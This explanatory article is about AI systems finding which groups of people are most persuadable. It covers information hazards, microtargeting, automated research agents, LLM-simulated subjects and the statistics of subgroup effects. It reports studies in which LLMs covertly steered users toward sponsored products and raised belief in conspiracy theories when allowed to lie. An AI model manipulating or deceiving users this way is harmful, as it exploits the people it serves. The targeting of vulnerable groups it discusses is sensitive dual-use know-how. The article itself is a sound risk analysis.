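# Judging and Handling AI-Discovered Findings About Who Is Most Persuadable

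## What findings about who is persuadable are and why they may be hazardous

Persuadability is how much a given attempt at persuasion changes a person's belief or behaviour, compared with no attempt. A persuadability finding shows that the same attempt has more effect on one group of people than on others. The characteristic that distinguishes that group is a susceptibility factor. It might be a lasting trait, such as a habit of trusting strangers, or a passing state, such as exhaustion.

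Researchers usually get such a result by picking a group in advance and running an experiment on it. An AI system can instead search records of many thousands of conversations or experiments and report whichever groups stand out, including groups nobody thought to ask about. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can converse and write, also take part in many of those conversations, so the same technology can produce the records and then search them.

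Findings about who is persuadable are useful to both honest and dishonest people. A bank that knows which customers fraudsters persuade most easily can delay those customers' large transfers, but a fraudster with the same knowledge can target them. Anyone who holds such a finding, whether a researcher, a reviewer or a company, therefore has to decide what to do with it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and microtargeting

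A shop assistant selling smoke alarms can show a customer the test results and the price, and the customer can check both and walk away. This is rational persuasion, which *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes as offering reasons that people can think about and evaluate. If the assistant instead learns that a neighbour's house burned down last week, and plays up the customer's fear until the customer buys the most expensive model, that is manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect.

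Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Susser and colleagues hold that it is always hidden, because an influence that people notice becomes one more thing they can take into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples, since both are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative. The definition above is closer to Joel Rudinow's 1978 proposal, which defines manipulation in terms of deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Weakness matters most here, since a susceptibility factor may well be a weakness that someone could play on.

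A finding that a group is easily persuaded needs more evidence before anyone reads it as a finding that the group is easily manipulated. An experiment that records only whether people changed their minds cannot separate those who responded to good reasons from those who gave way under pressure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested an AI model on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. They called their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because either kind of influence could change a person's beliefs. They also found that how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded.

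A persuader can use knowledge about people in two ways. Selection means using a finding about persuadability to choose whom to contact, as when a gym posts the same leaflet only to people who have just moved to the area. Tailoring means changing the message to suit the recipient, as when the gym posts leaflets to the whole town but tells parents about the crèche and students about the discount. Microtargeting is selection, tailoring or both, based on data about individuals.

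There are real cases in politics. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) divides micro-targeting into collecting personal data, using the data to find groups likely to be susceptible to a message (selection), and sending those groups tailored messages (tailoring). In one case of selection, the Dutch party DENK singled out people who used a particular type of SIM card. As an example of tailoring, *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes a party that stresses family aid to families and student benefits to students.

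Choosing whom to approach differs from choosing what to say to them. The distinction matters because the evidence for the two differs, and because a persuadability finding bears most directly on the choice of whom to approach. For example, the finding that bereaved people buy more when an assistant recommends something would help a seller decide whom to approach, but not which words to use.

### An invented example

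The following case is invented, including the numbers. A company runs a shopping assistant, an LLM that chats with users about what to buy. In 100,000 conversations, each with a different user, the assistant randomly shows or withholds a product recommendation with equal probability. An AI system later analyses the records and reports that the recommendation raises the purchase rate by 12 percentage points among 2,000 recently bereaved users and by 3 points among everyone else.

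The coin toss makes the users who saw the recommendation similar, on the whole, to those who did not, so the company can attribute a difference in purchases to the recommendation. The average effect is the difference across all users. A group-specific effect is the difference within one kind of user, such as the bereaved. If 20 in every 100 bereaved users would buy anyway, an effect of 12 percentage points means that 32 in 100 buy after seeing the recommendation.

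Persuadability is therefore different from how much a user buys. In this experiment, a user who orders something every day regardless of what the assistant does has a persuadability of zero, and a user who almost never buys may have a high one. A company that ranked its users by spending would not be ranking them by persuadability.

An average can also hide a group almost completely. Here the average effect is 3.18 points (2% of users at 12 points and 98% at 3), so close to 3 that nobody looking only at the average would suspect that the bereaved respond differently. This is a large part of why an AI system's search could find effects that ordinary reporting misses.

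If the 12 points are real, they could mean that grief wears down people's resistance and the assistant exploits it. But people who have just lost someone may also need things they have never had to buy before, and a recommendation may save them a painful hour of searching. Purchases alone don't show which explanation is right. Evidence on regret, returned goods or product quality would help.

The example has a fairly close counterpart in real research. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book from a large catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a conventional search engine put sponsored books near the top of its results, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would give. When an LLM was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books,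 61.2% did. When the chat listed sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions, 26.8% chose one, so nearly all of the effect came from what the model wrote.

Only 22.3% of participants whom the LLM was actively persuading reported any bias. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning, people still chose sponsored books 55.5% of the time, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Salvi and colleagues also tested a measure that would help with the bereaved shoppers. They let people swap their book for a dollar, then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, so some people thought less of their choice once they knew how they had come to make it, though most who had kept their book still kept it. These figures are averages over everyone in each condition, whereas the invented finding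 is about which people are persuaded most.

### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Dual-use research has results that can be used for both good and harm. The European Commission's *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2021) gives the example of a study of weak points in airport security, which could help airports fix them or help an attacker exploit them. The note's list of research vulnerable to misuse includes work on vulnerable groups and behavioural profiling.

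Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details, from idea hazards, which come from a general idea that a capable person could act on without the details. In the example of the bereaved shoppers, the idea is that grieving people respond more to recommendations, and the data is the list of 2,000 users or a program that recognises grief from the way someone types. The holder of the finding can release one without the other. The idea is easy to guess and impossible to take back once released, while the data would save an exploiter real work. Publishing an idea can be harmful even if people could have guessed it, because, as Bostrom adds, someone looking for a way to do harm has many options to search through, and drawing attention to one that is already known can raise the risk.

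Persuasion by AI is itself dual-use in this sense. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for or against it. When permitted to lie, the models substantially raised belief when they argued for the theory and lowered it when they argued against it. Instructing a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, which suggests that those who deploy a persuasive system have considerable control over which purpose it serves.

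### Why the question is live

Knowing who is persuadable matters more when persuasion is cheap and effective. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that it has become both, at least in text. The study, published in June 2026 and revised in November, covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion.

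In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the debaters by roughly 4 to 6. The gap with the debaters was smaller after they had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place.

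In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the volume of information it provided. The AI wrote almost 300 words per message and replied within a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted the amount of persuasion very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well,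 and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

The result from the slowed-down AI is strong evidence that throughput matters. Throughput probably matters because it lets the AI make more claims, but this is less certain because the evidence is mostly correlational. The researchers don't settle why more claims would persuade people. They suggest, among other possibilities, that a longer list is more likely to contain the argument a particular person is most receptive to. If so, an AI could get some of the benefit of knowing its audience without knowing anything about it, and a persuadability finding would be somewhat less useful to an exploiter than one might expect.

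The study compares how far AI and human experts move people, rather than which people move most. AI moved people further than the experts did in 45 of 49 subgroups, but the subgroups could still differ greatly in how persuadable they are.

There are good reasons not to treat these numbers as a forecast. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable), and the effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) accepts the laboratory result but objects that the set-ups are contrived and the donations tiny. Because AI persuasion has had only a modest visible impact, Linch guesses that its real-world ability is between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. Linch also notes that academic studies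 lag behind the newest models, which may therefore be more persuasive than the studies suggest.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Simon cites an estimate that LLM persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the price of reaching people, against $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is real but not transformative. Still, if attention is scarce, knowing whom to target could be worth more. A shopping assistant doesn't have to seek attention, because its users come to it.

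Researchers have begun to treat some of this material as sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues released their data and 24 example conversations but kept the remaining transcripts private, under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work. They explain that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes could help someone train a more persuasive model. An AI system could also search labelled transcripts for persuadable groups.

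### The decisions, in order

The company with the bereaved shoppers faces six decisions. The order matters, since a "no" to an early one can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Is the finding true?** The AI system may have compared hundreds of groups before it reported this one, and some group will always come out on top by luck. It also had to infer somehow that these users were bereaved.
2. **Does it generalise?** The effect might hold for one assistant, one range of products and one country. Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed between topics and between countries, so this is a serious worry.
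3. **What would it add for an exploiter?** The added gain is what someone can do with the finding beyond what they could do without it. Most swindlers can guess that grief makes people vulnerable, so what counts is how much better they would do with the number, or with a tool that detects grief.
4. **What would it add for a protector?** The company could switch off recommendations for these users or give them longer to return goods. A bank or a bereavement charity might use the finding too, provided that it can act on it.
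5. **What should the company release?** It could publish everything, publish the general result without the means of identifying people, or say nothing. It could also choose gated release, which means giving the sensitive part only to vetted users under conditions.
6. **What can law control instead?** Secrecy does nothing to stop the company itself from using the finding to sell more to grieving people. Rules on conduct might: the EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits AI practices that exploit certain vulnerabilities where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

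## How AI systems find out who is persuadable

In the invented example, an AI system goes through the records and reports that bereaved shoppers respond more to recommendations. Researchers have built real systems that could reach such a finding. Some search existing records, some run new experiments on people, and some have a language model stand in for the people. So far these systems have mostly found which messages persuade, and they have found very little about which people are persuaded.

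### Searching existing records

In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) present ExperiGen, a system of two LLM agents (LLMs that carry out a series of steps and use tools such as a code interpreter). One of the datasets they gave it comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to change their minds. Each record holds a counterargument, details such as its posting time, and whether it changed the original poster's mind.

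A search begins with an agent called the Generator, which receives a summary of the dataset, a few sample records and a list of the hypotheses accepted so far. It proposes a new hypothesis that is plausible and unlike those on the list, for example that longer counterarguments are more persuasive. The other agent, the Experimenter, makes this measurable by adding a column (a "feature") to the dataset with the length of every counterargument. Code can count the words, but for a feature such as "contains an emotional appeal", an LLM reads and labels each record.

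The Experimenter then picks a statistical test, decides which other variables to hold constant, runs the test and returns the result with comments. If longer arguments do better but also contain more citations, for example, the Generator can propose a refined hypothesis that takes citations into account. The agents repeat this a fixed number of times before starting again from a fresh hypothesis.

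Refinement can also eliminate a hypothesis. In a dataset of speeches from the US Congress, ExperiGen found that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, a pattern that an earlier automated method had accepted. But 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority, and the majority party is the main user of the phrase. Once the Experimenter took the session into account, the pattern vanished, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. A search for persuadable people could go wrong in the same way. If an assistant made most of its recommendations to bereaved users in December, those users might look persuadable only because everybody buys more then.

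ExperiGen accepts a hypothesis only if its p-value is below $\alpha/T$. The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, $\alpha$ is the usual significance threshold, and $T$ is the number of rounds of refinement. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and four rounds, the threshold is 0.0125. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, is stricter because each round gives another chance of finding a pattern by luck.

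It doesn't make up for the number of fresh starts, though. Suppose a run has 30 of them, each with an independent 5% chance of accepting something false, and the data contain no real patterns. The chance of at least one false acceptance is then $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. Sengupta and colleagues have another safeguard that is probably more important. They count hypotheses as valid only if the features predict the outcome in records held back from the search.

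ExperiGen's reported false discovery rate is below 5%, against 20–25% for earlier methods. The term normally means the share of accepted findings that are false, but here it means the share that human experts rejected on review. An expert can spot a mistake like the one about Congress, but may well accept a hypothesis that is plausible and false. This limitation matters because LLMs are good at proposing plausible hypotheses.

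ExperiGen can also miss true findings. Sengupta and colleagues gave the Experimenter 20 hypotheses from peer-reviewed studies to test. It confirmed 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones with Qwen3-32B, the default model, and 90% and 70% with OpenAI's o3. The hard ones included interaction effects, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Persuadability findings are interaction effects, because the effect of a message depends on who receives it, so they are among the harder findings for such a system to test. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

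Five senior academics then reviewed 25 of the hypotheses about persuasion on ChangeMyView and rated 88% of them as novel. The share rated worth pursuing is 70% in the paper's abstract and 76% in its results section, but only 76% is possible with 25 hypotheses (19 of 25). There were 25 ratings in all, so each hypothesis apparently had a single reader, and another academic might have judged it differently. A literature search found no earlier peer-reviewed record of about 40% of the significant hypotheses across all the datasets. An exploiter could have read the other 60% or so in a journal, which matters when estimating how much an automated finding adds.

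The paper's most striking result, a 344% rise in the raw number of sign-ups in a commercial test, has little to do with persuadability. ExperiGen had suggested that sign-up forms on web pages do better when they are centred horizontally and have a soft shadow. A Fortune 500 consumer brand split its page traffic evenly between its existing design and a new one that followed this advice. The new design collected about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one about 3,400. This increase doesn't measure a change in anybody's beliefs, and part of it may only reflect how easy the old form was to overlook. Still, the test is good evidence that an automated search can find something that works on real people.

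The persuasion findings that Sengupta and colleagues highlight are also about the argument, not its recipient. Making concessions helps, and so does presenting a problem as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question. From these two results, the Generator proposed the more general idea that arguments work better when they widen the range of options the other person can see. ExperiGen also found that counterarguments from the first people to reply succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for later ones. Replying early may help, but the forum's best debaters may also be quick to reply.

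### Running experiments on people

A system that runs its own experiments can collect data that existing records don't contain. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built a system at Stanford that does this without a researcher running each study. They tried it on an old and harmless psychology question about which of two sequences of coin flips looks more random. Most people feel that HTTHHHTH is more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

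AUTO-PSYCH runs experiments in an outer loop and improves theories in an inner loop. Each theory is a short program that gives the probability that a person will choose one sequence over the other. The system starts with four theories adapted from the scientific literature.

In the outer loop, an LLM agent generates 100 to 300 candidate pairs of sequences and scores each by its expected information gain, or how much people's answers would help distinguish the competing theories. Asking people about a pair is a waste of money if every theory predicts the same answer. Another agent writes the experiment as a web page, recruits participants through Prolific (a website where people take part in studies for pay), and downloads the data when they finish.

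The inner loop then fits every theory to the data. A critic agent takes the best one and looks for ways real answers differ from the theory's predictions. It might find, for instance, that people dislike long runs of heads more than the theory predicts. A theorist agent uses the criticism to write new theories. After two passes, the system adds the best theory to the collection, and the outer loop designs the next experiment. When Prystawski and colleagues removed the inner loop, the system became notably worse at recovering theories they had planted in artificial data.

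AUTO-PSYCH ran three independent sequences of experiments on people. Each sequence had three rounds of 40 participants, and collecting the data for a round took 25 to 48 minutes. One sequence produced a theory that clearly beat the four from the literature. Another produced two theories that did so and were virtually tied. In the remaining sequence, the new theory was only slightly better than the best existing one. On the pooled data, the best new theory accounted for 83% of the explainable variation.

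This shows that an AI system can go from a question to a tested theory of human behaviour in hours, at least when the question is this tidy. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because nobody can list every possible argument about a tax the way the system can list every possible pair of short coin-flip sequences. The system also didn't look for differences between people. Prystawski and colleagues calculated explained variation from the average answers to each pair, and rounds of 40 people are too small to reveal much about particular groups.

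Even so, the approach isn't limited to coin flips. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes another system, AutoCog, that runs experiments on people and revises its theories without a researcher intervening. AutoCog logs every experiment it proposes, every result and every theory it drops. A log like that would show someone reviewing a persuadability finding how many groups the system had tried before it found the one it reported.

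### Simulating people

Simulation needs no new participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two common ways to simulate people. A researcher can give an LLM a set of characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and ask how a person like that would respond in an experiment. The researcher can also create a "digital twin" of a real person by giving the LLM an archive of that person's survey answers and interviews.

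Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the approach on 70 survey experiments in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026). The experiments used nationally representative US samples and included 469 effects and 119,330 participants. For each experiment, the researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative set of Americans would answer after seeing each version of the message. They took the difference between the simulated answers in two conditions as the predicted effect and compared it with the real one.

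The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts by people. This held for studies that weren't yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model can't simply have memorized the results. It was less accurate on 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many interventions at once), but expert forecasters did no better on those.

GPT-4 was much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. According to Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the published study, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones. A company that simulated its bereaved shoppers and got an effect of 12 points should therefore plan for a smaller one.

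Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested a possible misuse of this ability by asking whether GPT-4 could identify the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages might still help someone choose the most effective existing ones. The exaggerated effect sizes would hardly matter to that person, who needs only the ranking. But this too involves choosing messages. To choose people, the model would have to predict how the effect of one message differs from group to group, and the evidence that it can do this is much weaker.

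That evidence comes mainly from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlation between predicted and actual average effects was 0.85, but the raw correlation was close to zero for differences in a message's effect between men and women, or between Democrats and Republicans.

A raw correlation near zero could mean that GPT-4 couldn't predict who would respond more, or that there was little real difference to predict. Measured differences between groups are partly real and partly sampling noise, and no forecaster can predict the noise. Suppose the real differences between men and women vary from message to message with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. Even a perfect forecaster would then reach a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1^2+3^2}$,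 or about 0.32. The result from Hewitt and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to trust GPT-4's guesses about who is persuadable, but it doesn't prove that accurate guesses are impossible.

According to Bickley, the published version found that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. This does not overturn the near-zero result about differences between groups, because a model can be accurate within each group without predicting which group responds more. If one message moves women by 2 points and men by 3, and another moves women by 6 and men by 7, a model that predicts 2 and 6 for both sexes ranks the messages perfectly within each sex but does not predict that men respond more. We would expect good accuracy within groups if messages work in much the same order for everybody.

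Other work with GPT-4 suggests the same. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which the model recovered 76% of main effects (the average effects of single factors) but only 47% of interactions. Not all of those interactions involved differences between kinds of people, so the comparison is loose.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and there has been progress since. The *Nature* study got similarly high correlations from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues further trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies outside its training data, their best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% better (26% in another version of the abstract).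 That is a large gain, but matching the spread of answers is a different task from predicting whose answers a message will change.

More recent evidence suggests that simulated respondents still misrepresent groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that they tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some opinions look almost universal. In effect, the model also treats people in the same group as more alike than they are. These faults are particularly serious in a tool for finding persuadable groups, because they would tend to produce clear differences where the real ones are small or absent.

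Digital twins might avoid the problem, since they copy individuals rather than categories, but the results are mixed. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes earlier work that built simulated versions of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists five systematic distortions in twins, and Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a new study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. Even a twin that reproduced someone's current views exactly could be wrong about how easily that person's mind would change.

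van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, conclude that simulated people sometimes approximate real ones but are unreliable as substitutes, and they study ways to use the predictions alongside human data instead. This seems right for persuadability as well. A simulation can suggest that the bereaved are worth studying, perhaps in a few minutes and for a few dollars. Whether they really are more persuadable is something that only an experiment on people can settle.

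### From what persuades to who is persuaded

ExperiGen has produced findings about what persuades people, and GPT-4 has predicted such findings. AUTO-PSYCH studied something other than persuasion. None of these systems has yet produced a finding about who is persuadable and confirmed it on people. Talk2AI, a study of conversations between people and LLMs, bears more directly on that question. A model can also learn during training to treat persuadable users differently, even if nobody asked it to look for them.

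The obstacle for ExperiGen is more its data than its method. Its loop could test whether tired people are easier to persuade just as well as whether long arguments are more persuasive, but the first test would need records that ChangeMyView doesn't provide.

The records would have to describe the recipients. ChangeMyView shows little about the original posters beyond what they wrote. The description also has to date from before the attempt at persuasion. A person who has just lost an argument may well sound less confident, so a system that measured confidence afterwards could mistake the result of persuasion for its cause.

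Finding persuadable people also requires a comparison group that no one tried to persuade, because some posters on ChangeMyView might have changed their minds without reading any replies. These posters are unusual in that they chose to post on a forum where others argue against their views. A system that searched these records for persuadable posters could instead find those who were already wavering.

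Messages should be assigned at random, not by the persuader. On a forum, people choose whom to answer. If posters who write politely attract better arguments, they will seem easier to persuade even if they aren't. The Experimenter can hold some variables constant, as it did with the sessions of Congress, but only those that somebody recorded. Random assignment also balances the unrecorded ones, on average.

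Finally, there have to be a lot of people. Suppose that an experiment gives a message to half of its $N$ participants at random. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome, the standard error of the average effect (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

For the difference between the effect on one group and the effect on everyone else, where the group makes up a share $q$ of the participants, it is

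$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N\,q(1-q)}}.$$

When the group is half of the participants, the second standard error is twice the first, so the experiment needs four times as many people to be equally precise. When the group is 2% of the participants, like the bereaved shoppers, it needs about 51 times as many. An experiment large enough to show whether a message works can therefore be far too small to show whom it works best on.

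Some academic datasets nearly meet these requirements. For example, the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had control groups, but their 6,923 participants are too few for studying a group that makes up 2% of the total, which would be about 138 people spread over several experiments and conditions.

Companies that run LLM assistants are in a much better position. The company in the invented example already has random assignment and plenty of users, and it can infer what kind of person each user is from their conversations, perhaps without asking them anything. *The AI interviewer* cites research in which LLMs inferred people's Big Five traits, a standard set of personality dimensions, from free-form chats. With few changes, a system like ExperiGen could search such records for persuadable groups, and the company could test whatever it found on next month's users.

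## Checking that some people really are more persuadable

Anyone with a finding that one group is more persuadable needs to know whether the persuasive attempt changes that group's behaviour more than other people's, or whether the apparent difference came from chance, a poor measure or a missing comparison group.

### What a group-specific effect is

In the example of the bereaved shoppers, let $Y(1)$ be what a user does after seeing the recommendation and $Y(0)$ what the same user does without seeing it, with 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. The effect on that user is $Y(1) - Y(0)$. Nobody can observe it, because each user either sees the recommendation or doesn't. An experiment can only estimate its average among users who share some characteristics $x$:

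$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x].$$

This is the group-specific effect. $E$ stands for an average, and the part after the bar restricts that average to users whose characteristics $X$ equal $x$. For the bereaved, random assignment lets the company estimate the effect as 32% minus 20%, or 12 percentage points.

An AI system trained to predict who buys after a recommendation estimates $E[Y(1) \mid X = x]$, the probability of buying with the recommendation, rather than the recommendation's effect. Suppose that 60% of new parents buy with the recommendation and 59% without it. The system would rank new parents far above the bereaved, although the recommendation raises new parents' purchase rate by only one percentage point. The same mistake is easy to make with opinions, because many people who agree with a message after reading it already agreed with it before.

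### Why searches find false and exaggerated differences

If an AI system tests 500 groups at the usual 5% significance threshold and none of them really differs from everyone else, about 25 will still appear to differ.

Real differences between groups are also hard to measure. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers a study of two equally large groups in which the difference between their effects is half the average effect. In 2023, he explained the rule with the example of a treatment that moves one group by 15 points and the other by 25, so the average effect is 20 and the difference is 10.

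As the standard error formulas showed, measuring such a difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many people. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes four times as many again, or 16 times as many in total.

The figure of 16 depends on the assumption that the difference between the groups is half the average effect. If the treatment moved one group by 10 points and the other by 30, the study would need only four times as many people. If the treatment moved one group by 40 points and the other not at all, the study would need no extra people.

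A study sized only to detect the average effect will mostly miss real differences in persuadability and exaggerate the ones it finds. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has about a 10% chance of detecting a difference half that size. When it does detect one, its estimate is on average more than three times too large, because only an overestimate can reach statistical significance.

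The research-methods blog Data Colada points out that people often infer a difference between two groups because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, even though there may be no difference. Suppose a message moves women by 4 points and men by 3, each with a standard error of 1.9. Only the effect on women is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 1 point with a standard error of 2.7, which is no evidence that women are more persuadable.

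### Testing the finding about bereaved shoppers

Of the 2,000 bereaved users, about 1,000 saw the recommendation and 1,000 did not. If about 20% of users buy, the standard error of the effect on the bereaved is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{1000}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. The other 98,000 users are so numerous that they add almost nothing to the error. The gap between 12 points and 3 points is therefore about 5 standard errors. (Using the actual 32% rate among bereaved users who saw the recommendation brings this down to about 4.6.)

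If the company had picked the bereaved in advance, 2 standard errors would have been enough. If the AI system tested 500 groups, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below $0.05/500 = 0.0001$, or about 3.9 standard errors. The finding passes, but the 500 has to include everything the system tried, such as other definitions of "recently bereaved" and other outcomes. With ten variants of each group, there would be 5,000 tests and the threshold would rise to about 4.4.

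Passing the test is good evidence that the gap isn't zero, but poor evidence that it is 9 points. A gap had to measure at least 7 points (3.9 times 1.8) to pass, so a smaller real gap could pass only if chance inflated the measurement.

To check the finding, the company can repeat the experiment on another 100,000 users, having decided in advance how to label users as bereaved, which outcome to measure and how to analyse the data. Suppose the effects are now 8 points among the bereaved and 3 among everyone else. The 5-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors. Because the company tested only one group this time, a gap that large is enough to suggest that bereaved users really do respond more.

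The company should now use 5 points as its estimate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 8.5. Averaging the two months' estimates would bring back some of the first month's exaggeration. The drop from 9 doesn't mean that grief mattered less in the second month, because if the real gap was 5 points all along, the estimates that passed the threshold of 3.9 would average about 8.

A search this strict would also have had only about a 13% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap in a group this small. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat another group's absence from the report as evidence that it is no more persuadable than average.

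Even if the finding replicates, the label could be wrong, because the AI system inferred bereavement from conversations. If 3 in 10 of the labelled users had lost nobody and responded like everyone else, an effect of 8 points in the labelled group would imply about 10 points among those who were bereaved. Or the label might reflect something else, such as a habit of writing long personal messages. The company could check by asking a sample of users whether they had been bereaved, though that would be a delicate survey.

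### Auditing Talk2AI

Findings about who is persuadable can depend heavily on the measure and the comparison group, as one published example shows. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) studied 770 Italian adults who each talked to an LLM four times, a week apart, in spring 2025. Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) describe the dataset of these 3,080 conversations in *Talk2AI* as a resource for research on persuasion.

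Each participant discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with one of four LLMs, assigned at random. Participants first wrote at least 50 words about their position. In the early rounds, the website offered them ready-made replies that challenged the LLM, for example by asking whether it was sure. After ten exchanges, they used a slider to say how much the conversation had changed their views.

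People who reported more change tended to trust LLMs more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to have a higher need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). Trust in LLMs was the strongest predictor. Predictions from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, accounted for 34% of the variation in reported change ($R^2 = 0.34$).

Those answers may not be a good measure of persuasion. An agreeable person may say out of politeness that the conversation influenced them, and someone who trusts LLMs may too readily believe that one did. Carrillo and colleagues accept much of this and interpret the slider as a "subjective sense of having been influenced", not a direct measure of lasting change. Participants' conviction in their original arguments mostly stayed the same from week to week.

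The paper describes no comparison group that had no conversation or talked about a neutral topic. Random assignment among the four LLMs allows a fair comparison between them, but it can't show how any of them affected people's opinions. Writing about climate change every week for a month might shift someone's views even without an LLM, and it might do so more in people who enjoy effortful thinking. The $R^2$ therefore measures how well the forest predicts who reports a change, not the share of persuadability that scientists can now explain.

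Even as a measure of prediction, 0.34 may be too high. The researchers started with 58 features and kept the sets that predicted best. They then tested the forest by cross-validation, which trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. It is unclear from their description whether all four of a person's sessions stayed on the same side of that split. If they didn't, the forest could have used age and personality scores to match people across the split, and based its predictions partly on their answers from other weeks. A simpler statistical model explained 17% of the variation with measured factors.

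Dropout is another problem. The researchers invited 2,545 people, a sample representative of Italians aged 18 to 69, but only 814 completed all four sessions, and 770 remained after quality checks. Those who remained probably like talking to LLMs more than the others. This limits whom the finding covers and could also distort the profile. If distrustful people quit unless a conversation impressed them, the ones who stayed would report unusually large changes, which would make the link with trust look weaker than it is. A different pattern of quitting could make the link look stronger than it is.

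The title's claim that LLMs persuade *only* susceptible people is too strong. To support it, the study would have to show that LLMs have almost no effect on everyone else, which is impossible without a comparison group. The data also don't suggest such a sharp division, since answers between 60 and 90 on the 100-point slider were especially common. The study supports a narrower claim, that among Italians who kept talking to LLMs for four weeks, those who trusted LLMs more reported being influenced more.

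### Evidence that groups respond alike

Two larger sets of experiments did randomly assign people to different messages and found much less variation between groups than the Talk2AI title implies.

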